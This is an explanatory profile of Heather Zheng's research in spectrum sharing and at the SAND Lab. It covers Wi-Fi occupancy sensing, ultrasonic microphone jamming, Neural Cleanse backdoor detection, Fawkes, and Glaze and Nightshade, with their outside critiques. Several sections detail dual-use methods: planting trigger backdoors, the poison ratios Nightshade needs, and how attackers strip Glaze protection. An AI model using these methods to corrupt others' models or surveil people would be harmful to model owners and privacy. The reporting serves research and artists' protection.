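# Heather Zheng's work in the SAND Lab and on Glaze and Nightshade

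## Zheng's career and her research on sharing the radio spectrum

Haitao (Heather) Zheng is Neubauer Professor of Computer Science at the University of Chicago, where she and Ben Y. Zhao direct the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data). Members of the lab built Glaze and Nightshade, free programs that slightly alter pictures before artists post them online, in order to mislead AI image generators trained on them. A generator trained on pictures treated with Glaze learns a false version of the artist's style, while one trained on pictures treated with Nightshade learns to confuse one subject with another, such as cars with cows. In November 2026 the lab was still offering both programs through its website, The Glaze Project. Zheng first became known for research in a different field, the sharing of radio frequencies among wireless devices.

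These image generators produce a picture from a written description. They learn from captioned images, often billions, that their makers collect from the web. A part of the model called a feature extractor reduces each image to a list of numbers, and images that the model treats as similar get lists that are close together. These lists make up the model's *feature space*. A *perturbation* is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to move the image to a different place in feature space while a person sees little difference.

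*Style mimicry* means training or adjusting an image generator on one artist's works so that it imitates that artist. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. They cite a Reddit user who trained a model to copy the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert, then released the model publicly for free.

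*Data poisoning* means putting altered examples in training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a crude form in which the attacker pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Once the training data contain enough of these pairs, the model produces a cat when a user asks for a dog.

### Training and posts

Zheng entered Xi'an Jiaotong University in China at 15, in a class for highly gifted students, and graduated in 1995 at the top of her electrical engineering department. Her curriculum vitae from about 2006 describes the next ten years. She earned her doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland in 1999, under K. J. Ray Liu, with a dissertation on protecting images, video and other media against transmission errors. From 1999 to 2004 she worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey, then part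 of the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, and received the Bell Labs President's Gold Award in 2002. From 2004 to 2005 she was a researcher and project lead at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

She became interested in teaching through contact with students in Beijing, and in September 2005 she became an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She moved to Chicago in 2017.

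Zheng was already researching spectrum sharing in Beijing. MIT Technology Review's *Haitao Zheng* (2005), her entry in the magazine's TR35 list of 35 innovators under 35, credits her with creating algorithms at Microsoft that let different kinds of device "negotiate" over free frequencies and divide them efficiently and fairly.

### Idle frequencies in a crowded spectrum

Regulators have traditionally divided the radio spectrum into fixed bands and assigned each to a particular use, such as television, mobile phones, pagers or the military. The holder keeps the whole band even when no one is transmitting. In UC Santa Barbara's *Wireless Unjammed*, a magazine article from autumn 2006, Zheng says that up to 70% of the assigned spectrum may go unused at certain places and times of day, while devices without a frequency of their own compete for what remains. She was probably repeating an official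 estimate, since a news digest from April 2006, reproduced by UC Santa Barbara, attributes the same number to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator.

A *cognitive radio* finds unused frequencies and uses them without disturbing the licence holder. Engineers call the licence holder the primary user and everyone else a secondary user. For example, a laptop in a coffee shop, as a secondary user, would scan for an open channel, transmit on it, and free it when the laptop's owner left, or sooner if the primary user wanted it back.

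Finding a gap in the spectrum is easier than coordinating its use. If two laptops transmit in the same gap, their signals interfere and both transmissions can fail. A central server could prevent this by assigning channels, but every device would need a clear connection to it, and its workload would grow steeply with the number of devices. The devices could instead divide the channels among themselves by exchanging messages, but those messages would use some of the radio capacity the devices are trying to share.

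In 2006, Zheng proposed giving each device a set of decision rules so that it could act without sending messages. She called this device-centric spectrum management, and her curriculum vitae lists a paper of that title from November 2005, written with L. Cao. A device first takes idle channels. If it needs more, it takes channels from users who hold more than they need. The rules steer devices towards the channels with the fewest competitors, which makes the whole network more efficient. To follow them, a device only has to observe nearby radios. Zheng drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

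The scheme worked in simulation, but in autumn 2006 it was still unclear whether its rules would work for real people in a coffee shop. Zheng was setting up a test bed of 20 to 30 users, which she expected to have running "probably in a few months" and hoped to extend to students across the campus.

### Dividing the channels: a worked example

The message-free rules were meant to reduce the overhead of an earlier method, in which devices exchanged messages with their neighbours. *Utilization and fairness in spectrum assignment for opportunistic spectrum access* (Peng, Zheng and Zhao, 2006) describes that method in full.

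The first step is to work out which channels each device can use. Suppose a television station broadcasts on channel A and regulators protect reception within 2 km of it. A wireless access point 5 km from the station may also use channel A if it lowers its power so that its signal causes no interference beyond 3 km. An access point 2.5 km away would have to limit its interference to 0.5 km. If its equipment cannot transmit that weakly, it cannot use channel A. Lower power also makes a channel less useful, because the area an access point can cover shrinks with the square of its range.

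Peng and colleagues use a layout with three access points, I, II and III, and two channels, A and B. Access point II is inside the station's protected area and can use only B, while I and III can use either channel. I and III are close enough to interfere with each other on A, and all three interfere on B. Each channel can therefore serve only one access point at a time, so at least one of the three is left without a channel.

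To decide who gets what, each access point computes a score for every channel open to it:

score = value of the channel ÷ (1 + number of neighbours who could not use it at the same time)

Suppose every channel is worth 1. On channel A, access points I and III each have one rival, so they each score 1/2. On channel B, all three access points have two rivals and score 1/3. The highest score goes first, so a random draw decides whether I or III gets A. If access point I wins, III can no longer use A, and all three are tied at 1/3 on B. If the only aim is to maximize spectrum use, another random draw may also give B to access point I, leaving II and III with nothing.

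Peng and colleagues therefore wrote a second rule for cases where fairness matters. It gives priority to whichever device has received least so far and uses the score to pick that device's channel. Under this rule, access point I has the lowest priority after taking channel A, so channel B goes to II or III. The same amount of spectrum is in use, but by two access points instead of one.

Dividing by the number of rivals matters most when one device sits in the middle of several others. In a network with four devices and one channel, for example, the central device might interfere with the three around it, while those three are too far apart to interfere with one another. The channel is worth 1.5 to the central device and 1 to each of the others. If the device with the most to gain goes first, the central device takes the channel and the network's total is 1.5. If each device's gain is first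 divided by its number of rivals plus one, the central device scores 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, and each outer device scores 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The three outer devices then use the channel at once, and the total is 3.

Larger networks have no such easy solution. Peng and colleagues showed that finding the best assignment is a variant of graph colouring, the problem of colouring points so that no two linked points share a colour. It is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a practical amount of time. The scores offer a quicker way to find a good assignment. A central server can compute them for the whole network, or each device can broadcast its best score to its neighbours, let the highest scorer nearby choose a channel, and repeat until no channels are left to assign.

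The researchers tested the rules on simulated networks and averaged the results over 500 layouts. By default, each network had 10 channels, with 20 primary users and 10 secondary users placed at random in a square. They measured the average share of spectrum, the share of the worst-off device, and a fairness index that multiplies all the shares together, so one device with a very small share lowers the whole index. For comparison, they ran a version that picked devices and channels at random and a selfish version in which each device considered only its own gain. On small networks with five secondary users, they could also find the true optimum by checking every possible assignment.

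| Measure | Gain of both rule-based versions over random choice | Extra gain from counting rivals | Shortfall from the optimum when counting rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share | 30–50% | 5–30% | 0.08% |
| Worst-off device's share | 2- to 14-fold | 15–80% | 35% |
| Fairness index | 2- to 4-fold | 15–40% | 20% |

The paper's abstract reports throughput gains of up to 12-fold. Gains that large occurred only for the worst-off device, which random choice leaves with very little; the average device gained at most 50%. The shortcut also did least well against the optimum for the worst-off device, although random choice did far worse there, falling 76% short. Letting neighbours coordinate locally gave results close to those of a central server, again with a visible gap for the worst-off device, and took roughly half as many rounds.

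The simulations assumed that the radios did not move, that there was no noise, and that each secondary user knew the position and power of the primary users around it. Peng and colleagues call detecting this information about primary users a challenging open problem. They also note that the assignment has to be redone from scratch whenever a user moves, which would happen often in a place like a coffee shop.

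The paper also shows when Zheng began publishing with Zhao. Zheng and Peng (2005), *Collaboration and Fairness in Opportunistic Spectrum Access*, had presented part of the research at a conference in May 2005, while Zheng was at Microsoft and Chunyi Peng was at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The conference paper already represents the problem as a graph, and it does not list Zhao as an author. His name appears on the journal version a year later, when he and Zheng were both at Santa Barbara. Zheng's curriculum vitae from that time lists roughly four dozen journal and conference papers, and the only other one with Zhao is a 2006 paper on routing in sensor networks. The spectrum research was therefore under way before Zhao joined it, but the author list does not show which parts of the longer paper are his.

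### Honours

*Technology Review* put Zheng on its TR35 list in 2005, and in the spring of 2006 it named cognitive radio one of its ten emerging technologies and featured her research. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made her a Fellow in 2015, a rank it can give each year to at most one in a thousand of its voting members. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Heather Zheng named 2015 IEEE Fellow*, the citation was for dynamic spectrum access and cognitive radio networks, the subject she had begun studying in Beijing.

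In January 2023, the Association for Computing Machinery, the corresponding society for computer scientists, also elected Zheng a Fellow, one of 57 in its class of 2022. The University of Chicago said she was elected for her work in wireless networking and mobile computing. Shan and colleagues released the Glaze paper in February 2023, so it cannot have been a reason for her election.

According to the same announcement, Zheng "led or co-led" newer SAND Lab projects on protection against facial recognition and against eavesdropping smart devices. The phrase doesn't specify how she and Zhao divided the work. On her current university page, she lists copyright protection and the detection of fake content from generative AI first among her research areas, which shows that her focus has shifted. However, her standing among her peers came from wireless networking, and her share in the AI research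 has to be judged from the papers, the tests and her own accounts.

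## The SAND Lab's experiments on privacy and machine-learning security

Zheng and Zhao jointly supervise the SAND Lab's students, and all eight of their PhD students moved with them from Santa Barbara to Chicago in 2017. Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review in November 2024 that the two collaborate on every project and that each leads some. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, named two of Zheng and Zhao's PhD students, Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, as the leaders of Fawkes, a program that alters photographs of faces so that recognition models learn a false likeness.

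Before Glaze, some of the lab's privacy research dealt with the signals that household devices send and pick up, a subject close to Zheng's wireless research. Other projects dealt with neural networks, the kind of model used in face recognition and image generators.

### Detecting people through Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi devices transmit even when no one is using them, and most walls let the signals through. In *Et Tu Alexa?*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) studied what a stranger outside a building could learn from these signals without joining the network or decoding any data. They found that the stranger could work out which rooms had people moving in them with a single smartphone.

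A Wi-Fi signal reaches the phone by many paths, because it bounces off walls, furniture and people. When someone near the transmitter walks or sits down, some of the paths change and the signal fluctuates. Each transmission uses many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and the phone records the signal's strength on each one. The attack then computes an average fluctuation:

average fluctuation = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) ÷ n

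Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the signal strength on subcarrier 1 over a few seconds, and n is the number of subcarriers left after the software discards unreliable ones. The result rises when someone moves, and rises most when they are close to the transmitter, where a body blocks more of the signal paths. Each camera, router or voice assistant therefore acts as a motion sensor for its own room.

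The attacker first has to find out which room each device is in. They walk 25 to 50 metres past the building while the phone logs signal strength, and software estimates each device's position from how the signal weakens with distance. Reflections distort many of the readings, so the software repeats the estimate 1,000 times, each on a random 80% of the data, and accepts a position only if most of the estimates agree. With four rounds of measurements, it placed 92.6% of devices in the correct room. The attacker can then hide the phone near the wall and leave.

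The researchers tried this at 11 offices and apartments whose owners had volunteered, using 31 devices and more than 41 hours of recordings. With one device per room, the complete attack detected people in 80.6% of the five-second periods when a room was occupied. With four devices it detected them in 99.7%, but false alarms rose from 3.6% to 10.7%. An earlier method called LiFS, which requires the exact location of each transmitter, had a detection rate of only 46% with four devices.

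The attack cannot identify anyone, and it can mistake a cat or dog for a person. It also fails if thick concrete walls keep the signals in. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues had the Wi-Fi access point send extra signals to mask the ones from its devices. Detection fell to 47% and false alarms rose to 50%, which would make the attack useless to a burglar.

### The bracelet of silence

Several of the same researchers also studied how to jam microphones. Voice assistants have to listen continuously for their wake-up word, and people can't always tell what else a device records. The project began with a disagreement at home about having voice assistants there, according to Halfacree in *Bracelet-Like Jammer Blocks Smart Speakers, Other Microphones with Ultrasonic Noise*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, first examined how well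 existing jammers worked. A larger team then built a wrist-worn jammer that became known as the bracelet of silence.

*Wearable Microphone Jamming* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a bracelet that jams microphones by emitting ultrasound at 24 to 26 kHz, too high for people to hear. A microphone's amplifier distorts the ultrasound and turns part of it into noise at audible frequencies. This noise drowns out the voice in the recording, while people in the room hear the conversation normally.

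Other groups had already built ultrasonic jammers, but the user had to point them at the microphone. These jammers also had blind spots, where the waves from two emitters cancel out. Around a typical jammer with several emitters, 17% of locations within 1.2 metres were blind spots. The team arranged 23 emitters in a ring to cover more directions, and relied on the wearer's ordinary hand movements to shift the blind spots. The prototype weighed 135 grams and could run for about four hours.

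To test the bracelet, the researchers played recorded speech near two smartphones and gave the phones' recordings to IBM's speech recogniser. A small motor turned the bracelet by 15 degrees to imitate wrist movement. With the bracelet on, the recogniser got an average of 96.6% of the words wrong, compared with 57.6% for a $799 commercial jammer and 38.9% for a flat jammer built to an earlier research design. It got about 30% wrong without any jamming, so the flat jammer added little. Neither of the older designs had any noticeable effect when the microphone was behind the jammer.

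The bracelet also worked through paper, cloth and foam. It worked much less well when the microphone was in a box. The error rate was 41% through plastic and 47% through cardboard, compared with 38% and 40% with the jammer off. This is a serious weakness in a device meant to stop hidden microphones. Chen and colleagues say acoustic jamming in general has this problem, because solid materials block ultrasound differently from speech.

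In a separate study, 12 people took turns wearing the bracelet during a conversation and then read the recogniser's transcript. On average, they rated how well the bracelet protected their privacy at 5.4 out of 7, and all 12 said they would use it again. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings show that people liked the bracelet but do not measure how well it protected them.

The computer science department's news site, UChicago CS, credits the bracelet to three PhD students, two visiting students and faculty members Pedro Lopes, Zhao and Zheng. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction.

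### Neural Cleanse

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Wang's slides for a talk on *Neural Cleanse* use the example of a network that reads road signs. It recognises ordinary stop and yield signs, but identifies any sign carrying the trigger as a speed limit sign. An attacker can create such a backdoor by adding pictures with both the trigger and the wrong label to the training data. Tests on ordinary pictures won't reveal the backdoor, because those pictures don't contain the trigger.

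In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to find a backdoor's trigger without knowing what it looks like. For each label, their method searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to any picture, makes the network give it that label. In a clean network the pattern is normally large, since a stop sign has to be altered a good deal before it resembles a speed limit sign. If the network has a backdoor, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough to produce the label the backdoor targets. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is therefore suspect, and that pattern approximates the trigger.

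*Neural Cleanse* also describes two repairs. The owner can remove the neurons that react to the trigger or retrain the network until the trigger no longer affects it.

The method suited the backdoors that researchers were studying in 2019, which mostly used small, fixed patterns. Researchers later found others that it misses. Zhu, Ning and colleagues at Old Dominion University studied backdoors that make a network misclassify only one or a few chosen pictures. These need no trigger, so the search has nothing to reconstruct. Wang, Mei and colleagues at Rutgers pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a trigger can also be a change to the style of the whole image, which searches for a small patch also miss.

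### Fawkes

In *Fawkes*, the lab used data poisoning, the attack in *Neural Cleanse*, to protect people. The company Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs from the internet and trained a model to recognise the people in them without their consent. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed that people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on the photographs would learn the wrong face. They called the alteration a cloak.

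Suppose that Alice wants to post a photograph. Fawkes looks for the cloak that solves this problem:

minimise Dist( Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ) ) over δ, subject to |δ| < ρ

- x is Alice's photograph, and x_T is a photograph of a different person, the target T.
- δ is the cloak, a perturbation, and x ⊕ δ is Alice's photograph with the cloak added.
- Φ is a feature extractor, which gives a photograph's position in feature space.
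- Dist is the straight-line distance between two positions in feature space.
- |δ| is the visible change, measured by an index of how different two images look to people, and ρ is the limit on it. The main tests used a limit of 0.007, at which the change is barely detectable.

Fawkes moves Alice's photograph as close as it can to the target's in feature space without a visible change. To choose the target, it takes a random set of candidates from a public collection of faces and picks the person least like Alice.

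To solve the problem in practice, Fawkes replaces the strict limit with a penalty and minimises

Dist( Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ) ) + λ × max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the limit and grows once the cloak exceeds it. The number λ sets how heavily the excess counts. In the tests, the software adjusted each cloak in 1,000 small steps.

A model trained on the cloaked photographs associates Alice's name with a region near the target. When a street camera takes an ordinary picture of her, that picture falls in her real region, where the closest match is now someone else. The tracker's model doesn't have to include the target, but it does have to include other people. Fawkes protected the user 68% of the time when the model included only two people, and over 99% of the time when it included more than six.

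Cloaks computed with one feature extractor often worked less well against another, so the team trained its own extractors to ignore small perturbations. A cloak that still misleads such an extractor, which Shan and colleagues call a robust cloak, tends to mislead others as well. The protection rate is the share of ordinary photographs of the user that the tracker's model fails to recognise.

| Test | Protection rate |
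|---|---|
| Tracker uses the same extractor as the user | 100% |
| Tracker uses a different extractor, robust cloaks | 95–100% |
| Tracker trains a model from scratch, robust cloaks | 100% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ services, ordinary cloaks | 100%, 34% and 0% |
| The same three services, robust cloaks | 100% for each |
| Tracker's model is much more robust than the user's | 64% |
| More than 15% of the user's photographs are uncloaked | Below 39% |

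The perfect scores against the commercial services come from tests on a single face. The team uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one author and tested each service on 32 uncloaked ones. Blurring, added noise and compression did not defeat the cloaks without also making the tracker's model worse at recognising other people.

Uncloaked photographs were a bigger problem, because the user can't control what pictures friends and newspapers post. Shan and colleagues suggested opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures altered to lie close to the user's real face in feature space. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs had leaked.

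### The objection from later models

By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. That June, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that no tool of this kind could protect them. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't change the cloak, but the company can keep the photograph and try every new model on it for years. The cloak fails if any one of those models resists it.

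The researchers tested two ways to exploit this, using more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. One was to train a model to treat the cloaked and original versions of a face as the same person. Fawkes is public, so a company can do this by running it on faces it already has. An ordinary model misidentified 55–77% of photographs of people who had used Fawkes or a similar tool, LowKey, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Neither tool gave any advantage against the specially trained model. A separate detector could also pick out cloaked photographs almost perfectly.

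The other way to defeat Fawkes was to wait for a newer model. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model it had been designed to fool. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled several more, including its new target, Celeb1M, which made errors every time. However, it did not work against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. Updating didn't protect earlier users either. When half of a person's photographs had the old cloak and half the new one, Celeb1M made errors only 6% of the time.

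Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that one uncloaked photograph could greatly weaken the protection. Most people already have such photographs online, and a company could use only pictures from before the first cloaking tools appeared. The researchers concluded that privacy from face recognition would have to come from legislation.

The lab had anticipated part of this in the Fawkes paper, which warns that a later workaround could expose photographs people had already cloaked and says the lab is "under no illusion" that the system is future-proof. Zhao was more confident in 2020, when Clearview's chief executive suggested that the company could train on cloaked pictures. In an article by UChicago CS, Zhao replied that this would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company could not know which photographs of a user were cloaked. He also expected cloaked photographs to outnumber older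 ones over time. The 2021 experiments weakened both arguments by showing that a company can make its own cloaked examples to train on and that a few old photographs can be enough to recognise someone.

The lab later moved closer to its critics' position. In *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger, Shan, Zheng and Zhao write that none of the tools gives lasting protection against systems that keep changing. They accept that a tracker who keeps adapting may eventually defeat tools like Fawkes. They still consider the approach promising in principle, but it would have to corrupt all of a person's photographs consistently, including those from cameras in public places, and no existing tool could do that.

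*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) continues research on the problem, looking at protection against recognition systems that change their strategy. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the lab last updated Fawkes in May 2022, after more than 840,000 downloads. People could still download it in early 2026, but BGR found it unclear whether it worked against current AI. By then the lab had moved on to protecting art, after artists asked for a similar tool for their pictures.

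### What the order of authors can show

In computer science, the senior researcher on a project is often listed last among a paper's authors. Zheng is last, just after Zhao, on the Wi-Fi paper and both jammer papers. Their order is reversed on Neural Cleanse, Fawkes and the 2021 survey. This fits Heikkilä's report that each of them leads some projects, and suggests that Zheng led the research on sensing and Zhao the research on neural networks.

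It is weak evidence, though. On the sensing papers the faculty members are in alphabetical order, so Zheng may be last only because of her surname. The order on the neural-network papers is not alphabetical and was probably a deliberate choice. But Zhao was also last on the 2006 paper about dividing radio channels, which grew out of research Zheng had begun without him, so last place doesn't always show whose project it was. The students were not neatly divided between the two directors either, since Huiying Li worked on the bracelet, Neural Cleanse and Fawkes. The order of names also can't show which director had an idea, or how much either contributed to a project that students led.

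## Glaze and Nightshade: the tests and Zheng's part in the work

Glaze began after artists who knew of Fawkes wrote to the lab. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues date the first contact to September 2022. Lab members then joined online town halls with hundreds of professionals, including Emmy winners and artists from major film studios. One of these town halls took place that November. Several artists helped the team develop the tool, including Karla Ortiz, the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI image companies.

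Zhao took on the project. Shawn Shan led the design of the algorithm and later led Nightshade, while Jenna Cryan and Emily Wenger surveyed artists. Zheng co-authored the Glaze and Nightshade papers and advised Shan jointly with Zhao.

### The artist survey

The survey had 1,207 respondents, including 1,156 artists. Among the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 88% expected it to discourage students from studying art. More than 95% posted their work online. Of those, 53% expected to post less or take work down, if they hadn't already, and over half of this group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

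The artists also compared pictures before and after treatment with Glaze. At the strength the team chose for its main tests, 92% were willing to post the treated version on their own website. About a third would have accepted four times that strength, at which the change is clearly visible. Many already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies. The team recruited respondents through artists' professional networks, so the answers may overstate how worried artists in general were and how much damage to their pictures they would accept.

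### How Glaze works

Fawkes protected art poorly. A face-recognition model mainly keeps information about identity, but an image generator must rebuild the whole picture, so its feature space also records objects, positions and colours. A barely visible perturbation cannot change all of these much, so the team decided to concentrate the change on style. This was difficult because nobody has a formula for style. Impressionism may depend more on colour, for example, and cubism more on shape.

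Glaze avoids this problem with style transfer, which repaints a picture in another style while keeping its content. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, Zhao says the team uses the model itself to identify which parts of an image matter most to style.

The program first chooses a target style by measuring how far the artist's work is from other styles in feature space and picking at random from those that are moderately far away. A style that is too close would be useless, because few people would notice if imitations of an impressionist's work looked Fauvist instead.

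Glaze then makes a copy of the artwork in the target style. The rest of the calculation is the same as in Fawkes, except that the copy replaces the photograph of another person. Glaze alters the artwork to bring it as close to the copy in feature space as it can without exceeding a limit on the visible change.

Because the artwork and the copy show the same scene, they differ mainly in style, and the perturbation targets that difference. The artist posts the altered original and discards the copy.

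The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model treats as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

The team expected Glaze to withstand countermeasures better than Fawkes had. A face recogniser gives either the right name or the wrong one, so a weakened perturbation may achieve nothing, whereas an image generator can blend styles, so even a partial shift may spoil the imitation.

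### The team's tests of Glaze

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of 195 historical artists and four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures. They trained generators to imitate each artist, with and without Glaze. For 13 of the artists, survey participants compared four imitations with four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. The table gives the share who called it successful or very successful. The artist had used Glaze in every row except the first.

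| Test with Stable Diffusion or a commercial service | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Living artists, no Glaze | 4.6% |
| Living artists | 94.3% |
| Historical artists | 93.3% |
| Imitator's model uses a different feature extractor | Over 90% |
| Commercial mimicry service, living artists | 92.5% |
| Three-quarters of the artist's pictures are untreated | 87.2% |
| Lowest result against the countermeasures tested | Over 85% |

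The countermeasures included the special training that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used against Fawkes. This training made the generator less sensitive to Glaze but also made its pictures worse, and Glaze's success rate stayed above 88%.

These ratings count an imitation as a failure if it is in the wrong style or looks bad. That is reasonable, because a bad imitation is less of a threat to an artist's income. But the results then depend on how well the team trained its imitators. Someone with a better training method might get a usable copy from the same protected pictures, and this became the main issue in the outside tests.

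### How Nightshade works

Glaze targets models trained on a few pictures by one artist, most of them altered by the tool. Nightshade is meant to damage a general-purpose model for all its users, so a few altered pictures have to outweigh many more ordinary ones.

In the team's tests, the crude method of putting dog captions on cat pictures needed 500 to 1,000 examples to work, and software could easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog and a caption that fits it. It uses an image generator to make a typical picture of a cat, then alters the dog photograph until it is close to the cat picture in feature space. A person still sees a correctly captioned dog, but a model that trains on the picture learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

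In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues give two reasons why a few such pictures can be enough. Even an enormous training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. In one widely used collection, only about 0.1% of the images have captions that mention dogs. Ordinary pictures of dogs also vary a lot, so they change the model in different ways during training, while the poisoned pictures all push it towards the same typical cat.

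### How many poisoned pictures it takes

The team trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pictures each. With 50 poisoned pictures of a subject, the models produced the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. The effect spread to related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy" and "husky", so a user could not avoid it by rewording the request. Unrelated subjects were almost unaffected.

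Nightshade also worked when the artist's software and the developer's model used different designs, with success rates of at least 72% for 200 pictures. Filtering out suspicious pictures or replacing their captions made little difference.

The paper's headline figure of about 100 pictures applies to training sets of the size the team used. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the subject and related subjects, averaging 2% of that number. A collection of 600 million images has roughly 280,000 related to "fantasy". If the same ratio held, poisoning that word in a model trained on the whole collection would take about 5,600 pictures. That is a tiny fraction of the collection, but one artist would struggle to supply that many.

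After the team poisoned 250 subjects at once, with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL produced visibly worse images even for unrelated requests. Its score for matching pictures to captions fell from 0.33 to 0.24, while a model that outputs random noise scores 0.20. If the team mixed the 25,000 poisoned pictures with its usual 100,000 clean ones, a fifth of the new training data was poisoned.

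### Why many poisonings degrade a whole model

The Nightshade paper left the cause of this wider damage to later research. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated it in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Zheng is the last of the paper's five authors.

Ding and colleagues first looked at cross-attention, the part of a generator that links words to regions of a picture. When they poisoned "bird" with chandeliers, the word became linked to a clear chandelier shape. They then poisoned between 100 and 500 subjects at once, using only 40 pictures for each. As they poisoned more subjects, the regions linked to words like "seashell" and "balloon" gradually broke up into scattered noise, although nobody had poisoned those words. They call this collapse *implosion*.

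Their explanation is that the poisoned data become too contradictory to learn. They measure this with a quantity called alignment difficulty:

alignment difficulty = w × (average distance between a picture and its caption) + (1 − w) × (average mismatch between pairs of examples)

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. The mismatch for a pair is the difference between how far apart the two pictures are and how far apart their captions are. In good training data, similar pictures have similar captions, so the mismatch is small.

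Suppose the distance between two pictures, or between two captions, is 0 if they have the same subject and 1 if they don't. An ordinary picture of a bird and an ordinary picture of a chandelier are 1 apart, as are their captions, so their mismatch is 0. A poisoned picture with the caption "bird" and the features of a chandelier has a mismatch of 1 with each of them, because it shares only its caption with the ordinary bird and only its features with the ordinary chandelier.

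If only one subject is poisoned, these contradictions are a negligible part of the data, and the model learns the false connection. With hundreds of poisoned subjects, they affect much of what the model has to learn. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* proves, under simplified assumptions like those in the example, that the poisoned data can be arranged so that difficulty rises with the number of poisoned subjects. It then conjectures that above some level of difficulty, no practical model can learn all the connections, and models fall back on meaningless averages. Experiments with different datasets, models and training methods support the conjecture.

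The most extreme of the early experiments poisoned 500 subjects with 40 pictures each, so 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 40%, were poison. Ding and colleagues also note that a developer can recover by going back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Implosion could therefore waste a company's training run without destroying its product.

Researchers elsewhere have started to build on the analysis. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses it to look for ways to plant many backdoors in a generator without making the generator implode.

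### Outside tests of Glaze and Nightshade

The first serious challenge to Glaze came from Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*. They trained generators to imitate historical artists and used software to check whether the results were in the right style. The software recognised the style in 90.8% of imitations based on unprotected pictures and about 42% of those based on pictures protected by Glaze. After the researchers processed the protected pictures to weaken the perturbation, the figure rose to 87%. They tested a version of Glaze they had rebuilt from the published paper, not the program artists were using.

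Shan, Wu and colleagues, including Zheng, replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). They objected that IMPRESS had little effect for artists not famous enough to be in the generator's original training data. They also criticised the automatic scoring and found that IMPRESS made imitations of unprotected pictures worse.

The next test addressed the first two objections. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested the released program, version 1.1.1, on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. Human judges saw two imitations, one from a model trained on protected pictures and one from a model trained on unprotected pictures, and chose the better. They would choose the imitation based on protected pictures about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never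 if it worked perfectly.

They chose it 30% of the time even when the researchers had not tried to defeat Glaze. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in how the two teams trained their generators. With the most effective of four simple countermeasures, the typical figure rose to about 40%, and was similar for contemporary and historical artists. When the researchers used the best countermeasure for each picture, the imitations of most artists were as good as those made from unprotected art.

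This last comparison favours the imitator, who gets four attempts against one, although a real imitator could also make four. The judges were paid crowd workers, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Crowd workers may miss flaws that an artist would notice, but they are more like the people who buy illustrations. The sample of ten artists was also small, and protection varied widely among them. Even so, the study is strong evidence that Glaze 1.1.1 protected artists much less reliably than the original ratings suggested.

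The Glaze Project accepted much of this. Its own tests confirmed a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and it released Glaze 2.1 to resist the attack. It argued that removing the protection also removes detail from the art, especially in faces and textured pictures. This argument weakened when Hönig and colleagues shared their code, which produced better images than the project's own reconstruction of the attack. The project says that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but that results still vary by artist and that flat colours and familiar styles such as anime are more vulnerable. Its published evidence for 2.1 is a set of sample images, which is weaker evidence than the artist ratings in the original paper. The update also cannot protect copies of older pictures that someone has already downloaded, a problem Fawkes also had.

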